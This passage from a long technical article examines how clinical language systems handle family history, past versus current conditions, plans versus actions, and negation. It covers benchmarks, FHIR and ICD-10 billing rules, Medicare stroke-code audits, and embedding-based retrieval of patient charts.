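That answer is impossible if the patient is 39, but her age is in yet another passage. A better model might detect that the text starts mid-list and give no answer, but it couldn't infer that the cancer was the mother's.

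Overlapping the passages helps only if the heading falls within the overlap. Splitting the note at headings fails when a section is too long for one passage. Copying the heading onto every passage restores "Family History" but not "Mother", and here it would also turn "Never smoked" into a fact about a relative unless the program recognised the second heading. A more reliable method is to label each condition before splitting the note and store the experiencer with it. Stinard gained ten percentage points on family-history questions by keeping that label in the stored facts.

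### The 2019 shared task

*Family member information extraction via neural sequence labeling models* divides extracting family history into three steps: find the section, identify the relatives and conditions in it, and link each condition to the right relative. The main public test of the last two steps is a 2019 contest that Shen and colleagues helped organise. They took family history sections from notes at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and released 99 for training and 117 for testing. To protect privacy, they replaced names and dates and shuffled the relatives and illnesses among the documents.

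The organisers had already extracted the family history sections, so no team had to find them by their headings. They left out automatically generated text and sections that mixed family history with social history. Only blood relatives counted, so spouses were excluded.

In the first part, teams listed the relatives and conditions in each document. In the second, they linked each condition to a relative and a side of the family, and marked whether it was negated. The table compares the performance of the best system, which was BERT-based and came from the Harbin Institute of Technology, with the agreement between pairs of human annotators.

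| Task | Agreement between annotators (F1) | Best system (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding conditions | 0.738 | no separate score |
| Naming relatives | 0.593 (son) to 1.000 (daughter) | no separate score |
| Both together | 0.832 | 0.875 |
| Linking | 0.700 | 0.681 |

A coordinator settled the annotators' disagreements to produce the reference labels, and a system can be closer to those labels than two annotators are to each other. The system's higher score in the third row therefore doesn't mean that it read the notes better than people did. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted "diabetes" as a match for "type 2 diabetes". The annotators disagreed more about conditions than about most relatives, partly because they couldn't decide whether phrases such as "struggled with math" described a health problem.

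The best system found 83.7% of the relatives and conditions but only 62.7% of the links between them. Part of this drop comes from relatives and conditions it had already missed. If it missed them independently, it would have found both halves of about 70% of the links, so by this rough estimate it linked nearly nine in ten of the pairs it had found. The linking score also covers whether each relative was alive and healthy, on a scale that gives zero both to relatives who had died and to those living in poor health.

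Shen and colleagues say that the most common error in identifying relatives was losing track of who was related to whom. In their example, they treat Leo as the patient in a note that says "Owen's son (Samuel's paternal cousin) has been diagnosed with Asperger syndrome". Some systems recorded the boy as Leo's cousin, which the organisers counted as wrong. But the previous sentence lists Leo's suspected ADHD under "paternal family history", an odd place for a patient's own condition. It seems more natural to read Leo as the father and Samuel as the patient, with the brackets giving the boy's relationship to Samuel. If so, the reference label was wrong, and systems were right to record a paternal cousin.

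Two of the hard cases had little effect on the linking score. The annotators recorded whether a relative's illness was uncertain, but the teams didn't have to predict this. The organisers also left out statements about all relatives at once, such as "there were no reports of mental illness", so a system got no credit for linking them correctly.

The contest's biggest limitation as a test of assertion status is that almost every condition in a family history section belongs to a relative, so a system could win without deciding whether an illness was the patient's.

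### Language models since 2025

Miao (2025) tested that decision more directly by comparing fine-tuned clinical language models on 61 whole notes. The models had to identify the main complaint, the history of the present illness, and the past, family and social history. Only 45 of the 1,449 items in these notes were family history. The best model on this category got 8 wrong (17.8%), while another got 19 wrong (42.2%). The models did better on items under the correct heading, which suggests that removing headings would make them less accurate.

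Eight errors in 45 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 9% to 31%. That range is probably too narrow, because family history comes in lists, and a model that misreads one heading can get every illness below it wrong. All 8 errors could have come from a single note. The gap between the two models is probably too large to be just luck, but the 17.8% error rate is a poor guide to how the better model would do in another hospital.

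Scores for individual relatives in the 2019 contest are even less stable. The annotators' agreement on "son" was the lowest of any relative in the first part but a perfect 1.00 in the second. The first score could be based on as few as 8 matches, since its precision and recall equal 8/13 and 8/14.

A category can also be too rare to train or test a model on. For *Hybrid natural language processing tool for semantic annotation of medical texts*, Campillos-Llanos, Valverde-Mateos and Capllonch-Carrión (2025) labelled 1,200 Spanish texts about clinical trials. They had a label for family history but found too few examples to train a model on it. None appeared in the texts that more than one person labelled, so they couldn't measure agreement on it either. Their tool marks people as "patient", "family member" or "other", so it can identify a mother as a relative, but it doesn't record which illness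 she had.

BRIDGE, a benchmark for general language models by Wu and colleagues, includes 477 synthetic Norwegian sentences about family history. One task is to find the terms, and another is to link each condition to the person who has it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the best average on the benchmark's three Norwegian tasks, at 54.1 out of 100 without examples. That average combines these two tasks with a third, so it doesn't show where the model failed. None of these tests includes the strongest models of December 2026.

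### False diagnoses and lost risks

If a system attributes a mother's breast cancer to her daughter, a doctor might order follow-up scans for a cancer the daughter never had, or a researcher might count her as a survivor. If the system instead omits the mother's cancer, the daughter may miss screening she needs. *Extracting Family History of Patients From Clinical Narratives* cites a study in which women whose mother and sister both had breast cancer had 3.6 times the risk of women without that family history.

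The second error is harder to notice. A patient who reads her record may object to a cancer she never had, but she is less likely to spot a missing line about her mother. The error is also easy to build into software, because the simplest way to prevent false diagnoses is to ignore everything under "Family History".

Much family history information exists only as text. In *Acquisition of a Lexicon for Family History Information*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) point out that health records have no standard way to store it. *A Hybrid Model for Family History Information Identification and Relation Extraction* cites evidence that free-text notes hold more complete family histories than structured fields do.

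Doctors need the details of a patient's family history to decide who should have genetic testing. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that primary care doctors assess the risk of anyone with a personal or family history of breast cancer, according to *Using the CFIR 2.0 Framework to Assess the Implementation of GARDE*, an evaluation of software for finding patients at risk of hereditary cancer. Many of these doctors have too little time to collect a full family history. At the University of Utah, *Identifying Patients Who Meet Criteria for Genetic Testing of Hereditary Cancers* added family history from free text to a program that had checked patients against testing guidelines using only structured fields.

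Another approach is to ask the patient for the family history again. *Construction of an AI-Assisted Pedigree Mapping System for Hereditary Gynecological Tumors* describes software that asks patients about their relatives, checks that the family tree is consistent, and follows up on uncertain answers. A program that finds only "aunt, cancer" in an old note can't ask which aunt or which cancer, but it can record those details as unknown so that someone asks the patient at the next visit.

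## Past, current and planned conditions

"History of appendicitis" usually describes an illness that is over, while "history of heart failure" usually describes one the patient still has. The phrase "history of" only indicates that the condition began before the current visit, so readers need to know that appendicitis normally ends with treatment and heart failure normally doesn't.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2019), a health insurer, tells doctors not to write "history of" for heart failure without symptoms, because the phrase implies that a lifelong disease is gone. US coding rules use "personal history of" only for conditions that no longer exist and that nobody is treating, according to UTHealth Houston's *‘Personal History Of’*. But many doctors use the phrase more loosely. CodingIntel's *Nicoletti Notes July 2026* (2026) criticizes them for still writing "history of COPD, hypertension,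 and diabetes" about patients who have all three. The ambiguity has led to faulty labels in Stinard's ClinicalBench.

ConText, the rule-based program, labels the heart failure in "History of CHF, presenting with chest pain" as historical. Mowery, Harkema and colleagues (2009) report in *Distinguishing Historical from Current Problems in Clinical Reports* that it has a recall of 76% and a precision of 75% for historical conditions. To look for better cues, they had a physician label 854 conditions in 42 reports. His guideline was to call a condition historical if it began more than 14 days before the visit, though he could use his own judgment. A condition labeled historical under that guideline may still be present. For example, "no change" predicted the historical label, although a finding that hasn't changed is still there. "Chronic" predicted the recent label, apparently because doctors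 used it for long-standing problems they were treating at that visit.

"Resolved" clearly means that the condition has ended, and "stroke in May 2006" dates a single event. But a date doesn't show that a chronic disease such as diabetes is over, even in "diabetes, diagnosed 2015". "Status post" puts a procedure in the past, but the disease it treated may still be the reason the patient is in hospital. Mowery and colleagues found "status post" in a transfer diagnosis after a procedure to seal an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), where the correct label was "recent".

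A phrase can also cover two times. *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* describes a rule-based tool that labelled the attempts in "no current or past suicide attempts" as current, while the reference label was "historical". Either label leaves out one of the two times. The shorthand "2 x OD", for two overdoses, has no time cue, so the tool's default of "current" could mislabel overdoses from years ago.

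### One diagnosis across two admissions

Here are extracts from two invented notes about the same woman. DVT is deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and apixaban is a drug that prevents clotting.

> **Discharge summary, 8 March 2025.** Admitted 3 March with swollen left leg. Acute DVT on ultrasound. Started apixaban. Plan: stop in June if repeat scan is clear.

> **Admission note, 14 October 2025.** Admitted for gallbladder surgery. PMH: DVT March 2025, resolved. Acute DVT on ultrasound. Started apixaban.

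The last two sentences of the October note are copied from the March summary. They were true when a doctor first wrote them.

| Text | First written | Status then | Status on 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acute DVT on ultrasound" | March | present | past |
| "Started apixaban" | March | current treatment | unknown |
| "stop in June if repeat scan is clear" | March | planned | unknown |
| "DVT March 2025, resolved" | October | past | past |

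A label of past or present isn't enough to interpret these notes. A system also has to do four things:

- **Date each event.** The ultrasound took place during the March stay, but the clot may have formed several days earlier.
- **Put events in order.** The clot came before the apixaban, and both came before the gallbladder surgery.
- **Tell a plan from an action.** The March summary doesn't show whether the woman had the repeat scan or stopped the drug.
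- **Decide what is current.** The copied text describes an acute clot, and the line before it says the clot has resolved.

A surgeon who wrongly thinks the patient still takes apixaban might postpone the operation because of the bleeding risk, and one who wrongly assumes she stopped in June might operate too soon.

*Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* describes a set of Chinese hospital records in which each risk factor is labelled as occurring before, during or after a hospital stay, or as continuing. If a patient has no sign of diabetes during one stay but has it before the next, a reader can conclude that it appeared in between. This conclusion requires both records, and the first must be complete enough that diabetes would have been recorded if the patient had it.

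### Dating events

The most detailed recent test of dating clinical events is *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, to turn 52 discharge summaries into timelines. All the summaries came from hospital stays with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. The model split each summary into single events and tagged each event with an exact date written in the text, an approximate date worked out from the note, "pre-admission", or "indeterminate".

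The timelines contained 15,891 events. Human reviewers, guided by psychiatric clinicians, found 608 timing errors, about 4% of the events. Although this rate is low, 50 of the 52 timelines had at least one error, because each contained about 300 events on average. The reviewers found only 21 errors of any other kind, so the model was much better at copying what happened than at working out when it happened.

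Zhang and colleagues also had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, check the timelines. It found 602 timing errors, almost the same number as the reviewers, but many were different errors. The reviewers had found 175 cases in which the timeline gave a date to something that should have been tagged "pre-admission". Of these, 151 were medications and 24 were facts about the patient, such as age or sex. Gemini missed 169 of the 175. It also flagged 200 errors that the reviewers had not, most of them disagreements over date ranges or how precise a date should be.

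Some of the missed errors could mislead doctors, even though they may look harmless. A timeline that gives a home medication the admission date could make it look like a new treatment, when the patient is only continuing to take it. A doctor investigating a rash that began that day might then blame a drug the patient had taken for ten years.

The 4% error rate also doesn't show that Gemini can interpret "history of". The instructions put past illnesses, "status post" and undated chronic conditions under the same "pre-admission" tag. Childhood appendicitis and ongoing heart failure would both correctly get that tag, so the task didn't require the model to distinguish past conditions from current ones.

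In a French study, the difficulty was partly in the reference labels. Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, asked four open models for the dates that belonged to each rare disease or symptom in 42 hospital reports. They scored the answers against their own labels, and then a person checked the answers of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model with 73 billion parameters, against the text. For rare diseases, with a plain prompt and no examples, precision rose from 0.61 to 0.85. (The paper's discussion gives the rise as 0.53 to 0.85, but in its tables the 0.53 belongs to a different prompt, for which the human check gave 0.72.)

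Many of the answers that the reviewer changed from wrong to correct were dates the annotators had left out. One report described a seizure in 2013 and then gave the number of seizures per year in 2015 and 2018. The annotators had linked only the 2013 date, so the model was marked wrong for finding the other two. The reviewer checked only the dates that the model gave, so the check doesn't show how many dates the model missed.

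Qwen2.5 also made real mistakes:

- It took the date of a weight measurement, "05/05/2003: Weight = 42 kg", and applied it to events later in the text.
- It misread "ce jour" ("this day"), which can mean the day of the report or of an earlier visit.
- It gave the report's own date to events in the patient's past, even when the instructions told it to answer "None".
- It sometimes dated symptoms that the patient did not have. The prompt hadn't told it to skip negated symptoms.

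The task was harder when the date was farther from the disease in the text. For rare diseases, Qwen2.5's F1 was between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the prompt, when the two were within about 57 characters of each other, and between 0.20 and 0.57 when they were more than 315 characters apart.

Models in both studies tended to supply a date when they should have left one out. DeepSeek-R1 was the most extreme case when it was given a list of every date in the report and no worked examples. It found 92% of the correct dates for rare diseases, but only 13% of the dates it gave were right. A wrong date in a medical record is probably worse than a missing one, because a blank prompts someone to check.

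### Ordering events

Sometimes the order of events matters more than their dates, for example when a doctor needs to know whether a symptom began before or after a new drug. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could work out this order from 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination. Each model received a report and a list of its symptoms, and had to group the symptoms into stages from earliest to latest. In the main method, a second step checked each answer and sent it back for revision if necessary. Two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, got the whole order right in 37% and 36% of reports, respectively.

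Exact order is a strict test, since one symptom in the wrong group makes the whole answer wrong. The reference order is also debatable in places. In one example, a patient couldn't sleep on 20 February and also had muscle trouble, shingles and memory loss that month. GPT-4.1 first put the shingles and memory loss in the same stage, which the researchers counted as an error, but the order of the two is unclear in the shortened text they print. The reference seems to follow the order in which the report mentions them, and patients don't always describe symptoms in the order they began.

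GPT-4o mini drafted the reference orders, and human annotators accepted 90% of them unchanged. This may have favoured models that make the same assumptions. The checking step raised GPT-4.1's score by 9 percentage points, but Claude did slightly better without it, apparently because repeated revisions made some good answers worse.

Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, tested six large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM5 and Qwen3.5, on 40 discharge summaries. The models recovered between 25% and 49% of the events in the reference timelines. They scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for putting pairs of recovered events in the right order, where guessing would score about 0.5. The ordering score leaves out the events that the models missed, which were more than half of the total, so the complete timelines were worse than it suggests.

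The researchers also gave the models timestamped data from the hospital's structured records, such as laboratory results and drug administrations. In an invented stroke case, the text alone suggested that a drug was given 1.5 hours after admission, but the medication record showed that it was given at 6.5 hours. Across the 40 summaries, the extra data seemed to improve timing slightly, but only the improvement in DeepSeek V3.2's timestamps was statistically significant.

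Structured records can't replace the notes. Of 8,439 events that a model extracted from the notes, 35% had no counterpart in the structured records. The missing events included "no seizure-like activity" and "pain resolved", which readers need to tell absent and past conditions from current ones.

None of these models is among the strongest as of December 2026. Models newer than some of them still have trouble with time, and GPT-5.2 has confused past findings with current ones.

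### Telling plans from actions

"Will start metformin" and "started metformin" look similar, but only the second means that the patient has taken the drug. Labelling schemes date plans differently. The Chinese scheme places discharge advice to control blood sugar after the hospital stay, when the patient should follow it. Zhang and colleagues date a plan to the day of discharge, when the doctor made it, unless the text states another date. Both choices are reasonable, but neither records whether the patient followed the plan.

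A system must also link each plan to the right test or treatment. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes a US hospital that was moving to new record software and wanted to keep each patient's recommended interval until the next colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, extracted the intervals from old letters and reports for 118,181 patients. On 326 notes set aside for testing, its F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a rule-based program. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this test alone doesn't establish that the model was better.

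In two of those cases, GPT-4 Turbo gave an interval although the letter made no explicit recommendation about colonoscopy. One letter listed a repeat examination of the stomach in 2–3 years, a liver ultrasound every 6 months and a clinic visit in 3 months. The model recorded the 3 months until the clinic visit as the time until the next colonoscopy. In an earlier test, the older GPT-4 had read a recommendation to return at age 45 as an interval of 45 years.

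The team searched all the results for intervals shorter than 6 months or longer than 10 years. That check would flag both of these mistakes, but it would miss a plausible wrong answer, such as the other invented interval they mention, 7 years. The team's label on each imported interval was therefore useful, because it named the source document and included a request for the clinician to confirm the interval.

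### Copied text and conflicting notes

Some errors of time begin in a single sentence, while others appear only when a system combines information from different places.

| Source of the error | Example | Information needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | "History of heart failure" read as a past illness | how the disease usually develops |
| One sentence | "Age 45" read as 45 years | what the number measures |
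| Different parts of one note | The interval for a clinic visit given to a colonoscopy | which event each time belongs to |
| Different notes | "Acute DVT", copied from March, read as current in October | when someone first wrote the sentence |
| Different notes | A plan to stop apixaban read as proof that the patient stopped | a later note or medication record |

A model that reads sentences better should make fewer errors of the first three kinds. It could still mislabel the copied DVT, because the sentence is clear and "present" was the correct label when the doctor wrote it.

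Trusting the newest note fails in the example because the outdated sentence is in that note. Software could instead look for sentences that also appear in earlier notes and keep their original dates, which would date "Acute DVT on ultrasound" to March. But it couldn't discard all repeated text, since doctors also copy statements that remain true. "Heart failure" may appear in ten notes because the patient has had it throughout. To tell outdated statements from current ones, the software again needs information about which diseases last, as well as other evidence, such as a recent scan or an active prescription.

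The tests described here provide little evidence on how well models do this. He and colleagues and Bannour and colleagues used one report at a time, and Kumar and colleagues combined a summary only with structured data from the same hospital stay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reconcile duplicated or conflicting information across admissions. The colonoscopy project did have to choose between documents, but it could simply prefer the letter to the procedure report, because the letter usually included the pathology results and the final recommendation. There is rarely such a clear reason to prefer one admission note over another, especially when part of the newer one is copied from the older.

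## What billing codes and data standards keep of assertion status

Even a correct label helps nobody if it gets lost on the way into the structured record, the coded entries that programs can search without reading the notes. Take the woman in the opening example, whose note includes "Likely pneumonia on chest X-ray", and suppose that software has correctly labelled her pneumonia "possible". Four more steps often follow:

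1. The software looks up a code for "pneumonia". The code is the same whether she has it, may have it or doesn't have it.
2. It writes a record with the code and, if its designers planned for this, the label.
3. Another program copies the record into a bill or a research database, which may have no field for the label.
4. A doctor, researcher or language model searches for patients with pneumonia.

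If any of the first three steps drops the label, or the search ignores it, she looks like any other patient with pneumonia.

### The status fields in FHIR

Many health record systems exchange data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format published by HL7. HL7's *Resource Condition* specifies the record for a diagnosis. Two fields in that record cover most of assertion status. Clinical status shows whether the condition is, for example, active, in remission or resolved. Verification status shows how certain the diagnosis is, and HL7's *ConditionVerificationStatus* defines its six values.

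| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unconfirmed | There is too little evidence to assert the condition | "Query pneumonia, X-ray pending" |
| provisional | The diagnosis is tentative and still under consideration | "Likely pneumonia" |
| differential | The condition is one of several candidates | "Pneumonia or heart failure" |
| confirmed | There is enough evidence to assert the condition | "Pneumonia on CT" |
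| refuted | Later evidence ruled the condition out | "CT clear, not pneumonia" |
| entered in error | The entry was a mistake | A diagnosis typed into the wrong patient's record |

The woman's pneumonia should have the clinical status "active" and the verification status "provisional". But R5, the current version of FHIR, requires clinical status and makes verification status optional. A program that fills in only the required field can therefore produce a valid record of active pneumonia with no sign that the diagnosis is uncertain. HL7's draft of the next version, R6, has the same rule. In the older R4, both fields were optional in the basic structure, though clinical status was expected for most entries on a patient's problem list.

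FHIR offers less scope for recording absent conditions. HL7 notes that electronic records generally don't list conditions a patient doesn't have, with two exceptions. One is a condition that somebody considered present until later evidence refuted it. The other is an answer to a checklist question, such as "Are you pregnant?", which belongs in a different type of record. A record that marks a condition as refuted covers only one episode, so ruling out pneumonia in March doesn't rule it out in October.

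When a patient denies a condition, HL7 suggests recording the denial in the record's free-text note. That makes sense if the doctor believes the patient has the condition and the patient disagrees. But for an ordinary "denies chest pain", the record's code would name a symptom the patient doesn't have, and only someone who read the note would know.

The code itself can also include the status, as in "history of X", "no X" or "risk of X". One hospital might store an old pneumonia as "pneumonia" with the status "resolved", and another as "history of pneumonia". Both are valid, but a search designed for one could miss the other. Conditional symptoms have no field of their own, so "on exertion" has to go into the code or the note.

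### Relatives and research databases

HL7's *FamilyMemberHistory* describes a separate type of record for relatives' illnesses. Each record must include the relative's relationship to the patient, and each illness has a code with optional details such as age at onset. This separation protects well against attributing a mother's cancer to her daughter, since a search of the daughter's own conditions doesn't include these records. However, HL7 also allows "Family History of cardiovascular disease" as an entry among the patient's own conditions, and a program that shortened it to "cardiovascular disease" would attribute a relative's illness to the patient.

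This record has no field for the verification status of an illness. For the earlier example, "Father may have had a stroke in his forties", FHIR has fields for the father, the stroke and the age range, but "may" has to go into the free-text note.

FHIR distinguishes missing family history from negative family history. An empty list can carry the reason "not asked" or "nil known", and the record for a single relative can show that the patient doesn't know that person's history. That record can also hold a negative code, such as no history of breast cancer in the mother. "No family history of breast cancer" fits this structure less well, because it rules out one disease in every relative.

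Stinard points out that OMOP, a common format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of CONDITION_OCCURRENCE, its main table of conditions. Past diagnoses and family history go into a more general table of observations. A search of the main table should therefore return few conditions that the patient never had, but it can't distinguish a patient who denied chest pain from one who was never asked about it. The results also depend on conditions being labeled correctly before the data are loaded. If software misses a "denies", the symptom enters the main table as an ordinary condition.

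### Uncertain diagnoses in US billing

US hospitals and doctors report diagnoses with ICD-10-CM codes. Two federal agencies, CMS and NCHS, set the rules for October 2026 to September 2027 in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026). The rule for uncertain diagnoses depends on where the patient received care.

If a hospital inpatient's diagnosis is still "probable", "suspected" or "likely" at discharge, coders must "code the condition as if it existed". For outpatients, they must code the symptoms or abnormal test results instead of the uncertain diagnosis.

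| Wording in the note | Code after a hospital stay | Code after an outpatient visit |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| "Probable pneumonia" | pneumonia | cough, or the abnormal X-ray |
| "Cough, pneumonia ruled out" | cough | cough |
| "Pneumonia in 2019, resolved" | none, or personal history if it affects care | none, or personal history if it affects care |
| "Mother had breast cancer" | family history, if it affects care | family history, if it affects care |

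The inpatient rule exists because the tests and first treatment for a suspected disease closely match those for a confirmed one. The rule is reasonable for paying hospitals but makes cases harder to count, because the pneumonia code doesn't show which patients had a firm diagnosis. If a doctor writes that an inpatient has "either" one disease "or" another, coders report both as if confirmed, even when the patient can have only one.

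Hospitals also mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. If a diagnosis is still only suspected at discharge, they enter "yes" when the suspicion was based on symptoms or findings from the time of admission. The record can therefore mark a disease as present on admission even though the patient may never have had it.

The annotators of clinical notes disagreed about whether "consistent with" expresses uncertainty. The guidelines count it as uncertain in both inpatient and outpatient settings, even if the doctor meant it as a firm diagnosis. A model that reads the phrase as a doctor would could therefore choose the wrong outpatient code.

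Ruled-out conditions rarely get a code. Special observation codes exist for them, but these are mostly for people without related symptoms, and CMS and NCHS allow them only in "very limited circumstances". The chest pain that the woman denied would not appear on her bill.

Billing codes preserve past illnesses better, since these can get the "personal history of" codes mentioned earlier. Family history codes cover relatives' diseases that raise the patient's own risk. Both kinds of history can be recorded this way only if a code for them exists. For example, past infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* gets its own code in the 2027 set, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026).

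Coders may keep using an acute code for a heart attack for up to four weeks after it happens. After that, they use an aftercare code if the patient still needs care for it, or "old myocardial infarction" if not. An old stroke gets one kind of code if it left lasting damage, such as weakness on one side, and a personal history code if it didn't. To choose the right code, a model has to find the date of the event and any lasting effects, which may be in different notes.

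### Past strokes billed as new ones

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people eligible for Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. CMS pays the plans more for enrollees with certain diagnoses. A diagnosis of acute stroke raises the next year's payment, but a history of stroke does not.

In *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), the Inspector General's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) looked for enrollees with an acute stroke code from a doctor in 2020 but none from a hospital that year. The combination is implausible because an acute stroke needs prompt hospital treatment. The auditors found 240,401 such enrollees, and the plans had received about $477 million for their stroke codes, or roughly $2,000 per enrollee.

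They then checked a random sample of 97. In 93 cases the medical records didn't support an acute stroke, and in the other 4 the plans couldn't find the records. From this sample, they estimated overpayments of $462 million for 2021. HHS OIG said the right diagnosis in such cases was typically a history of stroke.

The 100% failure rate applies only to codes that already looked wrong, and the audit covered fewer than a third of the about 774,000 enrollees who had an acute stroke code in 2020. But the pattern is well established, since earlier audits of individual plans found no support for the stroke diagnosis in 1,146 of 1,185 cases.

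Money may explain some of these errors, but probably not all. HHS OIG's *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* covers patients who got their stroke codes under traditional Medicare and joined a private plan the following year, so the plans that benefited weren't yet covering them when doctors entered the codes. Heart attack codes have a similar problem. *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Inspector General's 2023 list of high-risk codes also includes some for acute heart attacks.

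No published test seems to measure how often language models code past strokes or heart attacks as acute. The audited codes date from 2020, so they aren't evidence about current models. But if researchers used such codes as reference labels, a model that correctly read "stroke in 2014" as past would be marked wrong, and a model trained on the codes could learn to make the same error.

Checking for a matching hospital diagnosis in the same year would catch many of these errors without anyone reading the notes. HHS OIG recommended that CMS stop payments for acute stroke codes that have no such match. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as not yet implemented.

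### Denied symptoms stored as present

*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) gives direct evidence of a language model pipeline reversing negations while assigning codes. It describes a system that suggests diagnoses, tested on 750 published case reports with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model compressed to run on ordinary computers. The model first rewrites a case as lists of present and denied symptoms. A separate step then matches each symptom to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs, by exact wording or similar meaning.

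Singh found 26 cases in which this step turned a denial into a positive finding. The examples went wrong in different ways:

| Text | Stored term | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denied: hemoptysis (coughing up blood) | Hemoptysis | The match ignored the denial |
| Denied: pain | Pain insensitivity | The match treated "no pain" as an inability to feel it |
| No remarkable family history | Hereditary fructose intolerance | The match linked "family history" to an inherited disease |

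In the first two examples, the model had already marked the symptom as denied, so the lookup lost the label. Matching "hemoptysis" alone and storing "denied" in a separate field would probably have prevented at least the first error. Singh doesn't report how many denials the system processed, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 26 cases.

These errors count double in one of the system's scores. The system records each symptom as +1 if present, −1 if denied and 0 if unrecorded. It then multiplies these values by a disease's expected pattern, adds the results and divides by the number of symptoms in the pattern. For a disease with ten expected symptoms, turning one denial into a positive finding moves that symptom from −1 to +1 and raises the score by 2/10, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1.

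The system also made the opposite mistake in a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It listed seven symptoms as absent, although the report had not explicitly denied six of them. The model had apparently added those six while rewriting the case. The correct diagnosis scored −0.024 and ranked last by that score, which rose to 0.073 after a researcher removed the six symptoms. Something else may also have changed at that step, because a second score, designed to ignore denied symptoms, fell from 0.512 to 0.284.

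### How much information is lost

Stinard, whose own system stores a label with every fact, measures the loss with entropy. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which label a mention has. If p is the share of mentions with each label, then

> H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose that ten patients' notes each mention pneumonia once, and that three mentions are present, five absent and two possible. The entropy is

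> 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

If a program stores all ten as present, the entropy falls to zero because every patient then has the same stored label. Stinard also gives an upper limit on such a program's faithfulness, which is 1 minus the share of mentions that are not present. Here that is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

This is the accuracy of always answering "present", which is the best fixed answer only when "present" is the most common label. In this example, always answering "absent" would score 0.5. In the real chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, firm statements that the patient had pneumonia were rare, so always answering "present" for pneumonia would score 0.07, while always answering "possible" would score 0.49.

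The same calculation works for the billing rules, if a missing code counts as information too:

| What is stored | Bits kept | Patients recorded as having pneumonia | Patients whose notes state it as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mention as present | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Inpatient codes | 1.00 | 5 | 3 |
| Outpatient codes | 0.88 | 3 | 3 |
| All three labels | 1.49 | 3 | 3 |

By this measure, the inpatient rule keeps slightly more information than the outpatient rule, although it gives a pneumonia code to two patients whose doctors weren't sure they had it. Entropy measures how varied the stored labels are, not whether they are correct. If a program swapped the "present" and "absent" labels, the entropy would still be 1.49 bits, but only the two "possible" labels would be correct.

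## Questions answered from a patient's whole chart

At a growing number of hospitals, clinicians can type a question about a patient and have a language model answer it from the chart. These charts can be very long. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the charts of 68 Stanford patients, which had a median of 400 notes each and as many as 9,319.

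Giving a model a whole chart is expensive, even when it fits in the context window, so many systems use retrieval to choose which passages the model sees. Retrieval can cause errors in assertion status, because splitting the notes can separate a condition from its heading, as in the example of the mother's breast cancer, and the search can pick the wrong passages.

### How a search by similarity works

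A typical system goes through five steps:

1. A program cuts the notes into passages of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors.
3. When a clinician asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
4. The program compares this vector with those of the passages and picks the most similar ones, perhaps the top five.
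5. A language model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer.

This method is called dense retrieval. Older methods, such as TF-IDF and BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

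The simplest vectors just count words. "Evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" have three words in common, and the second has one extra, so their cosine is

> 3 / (√3 × √4) ≈ 0.87

A radiologist might report the same X-ray as "no evidence of pneumonia" or "lungs are clear", but the two phrases share no words, so the cosine similarity of their word-count vectors is 0. Embedding models are much better at matching such phrases, though shared words still strongly influence their scores.

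### Why "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" lie close together

Embedding models often give similar vectors to sentences with opposite meanings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose vectors have a high cosine similarity. Most of the general-purpose embedding models evaluated in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a simple negation test.

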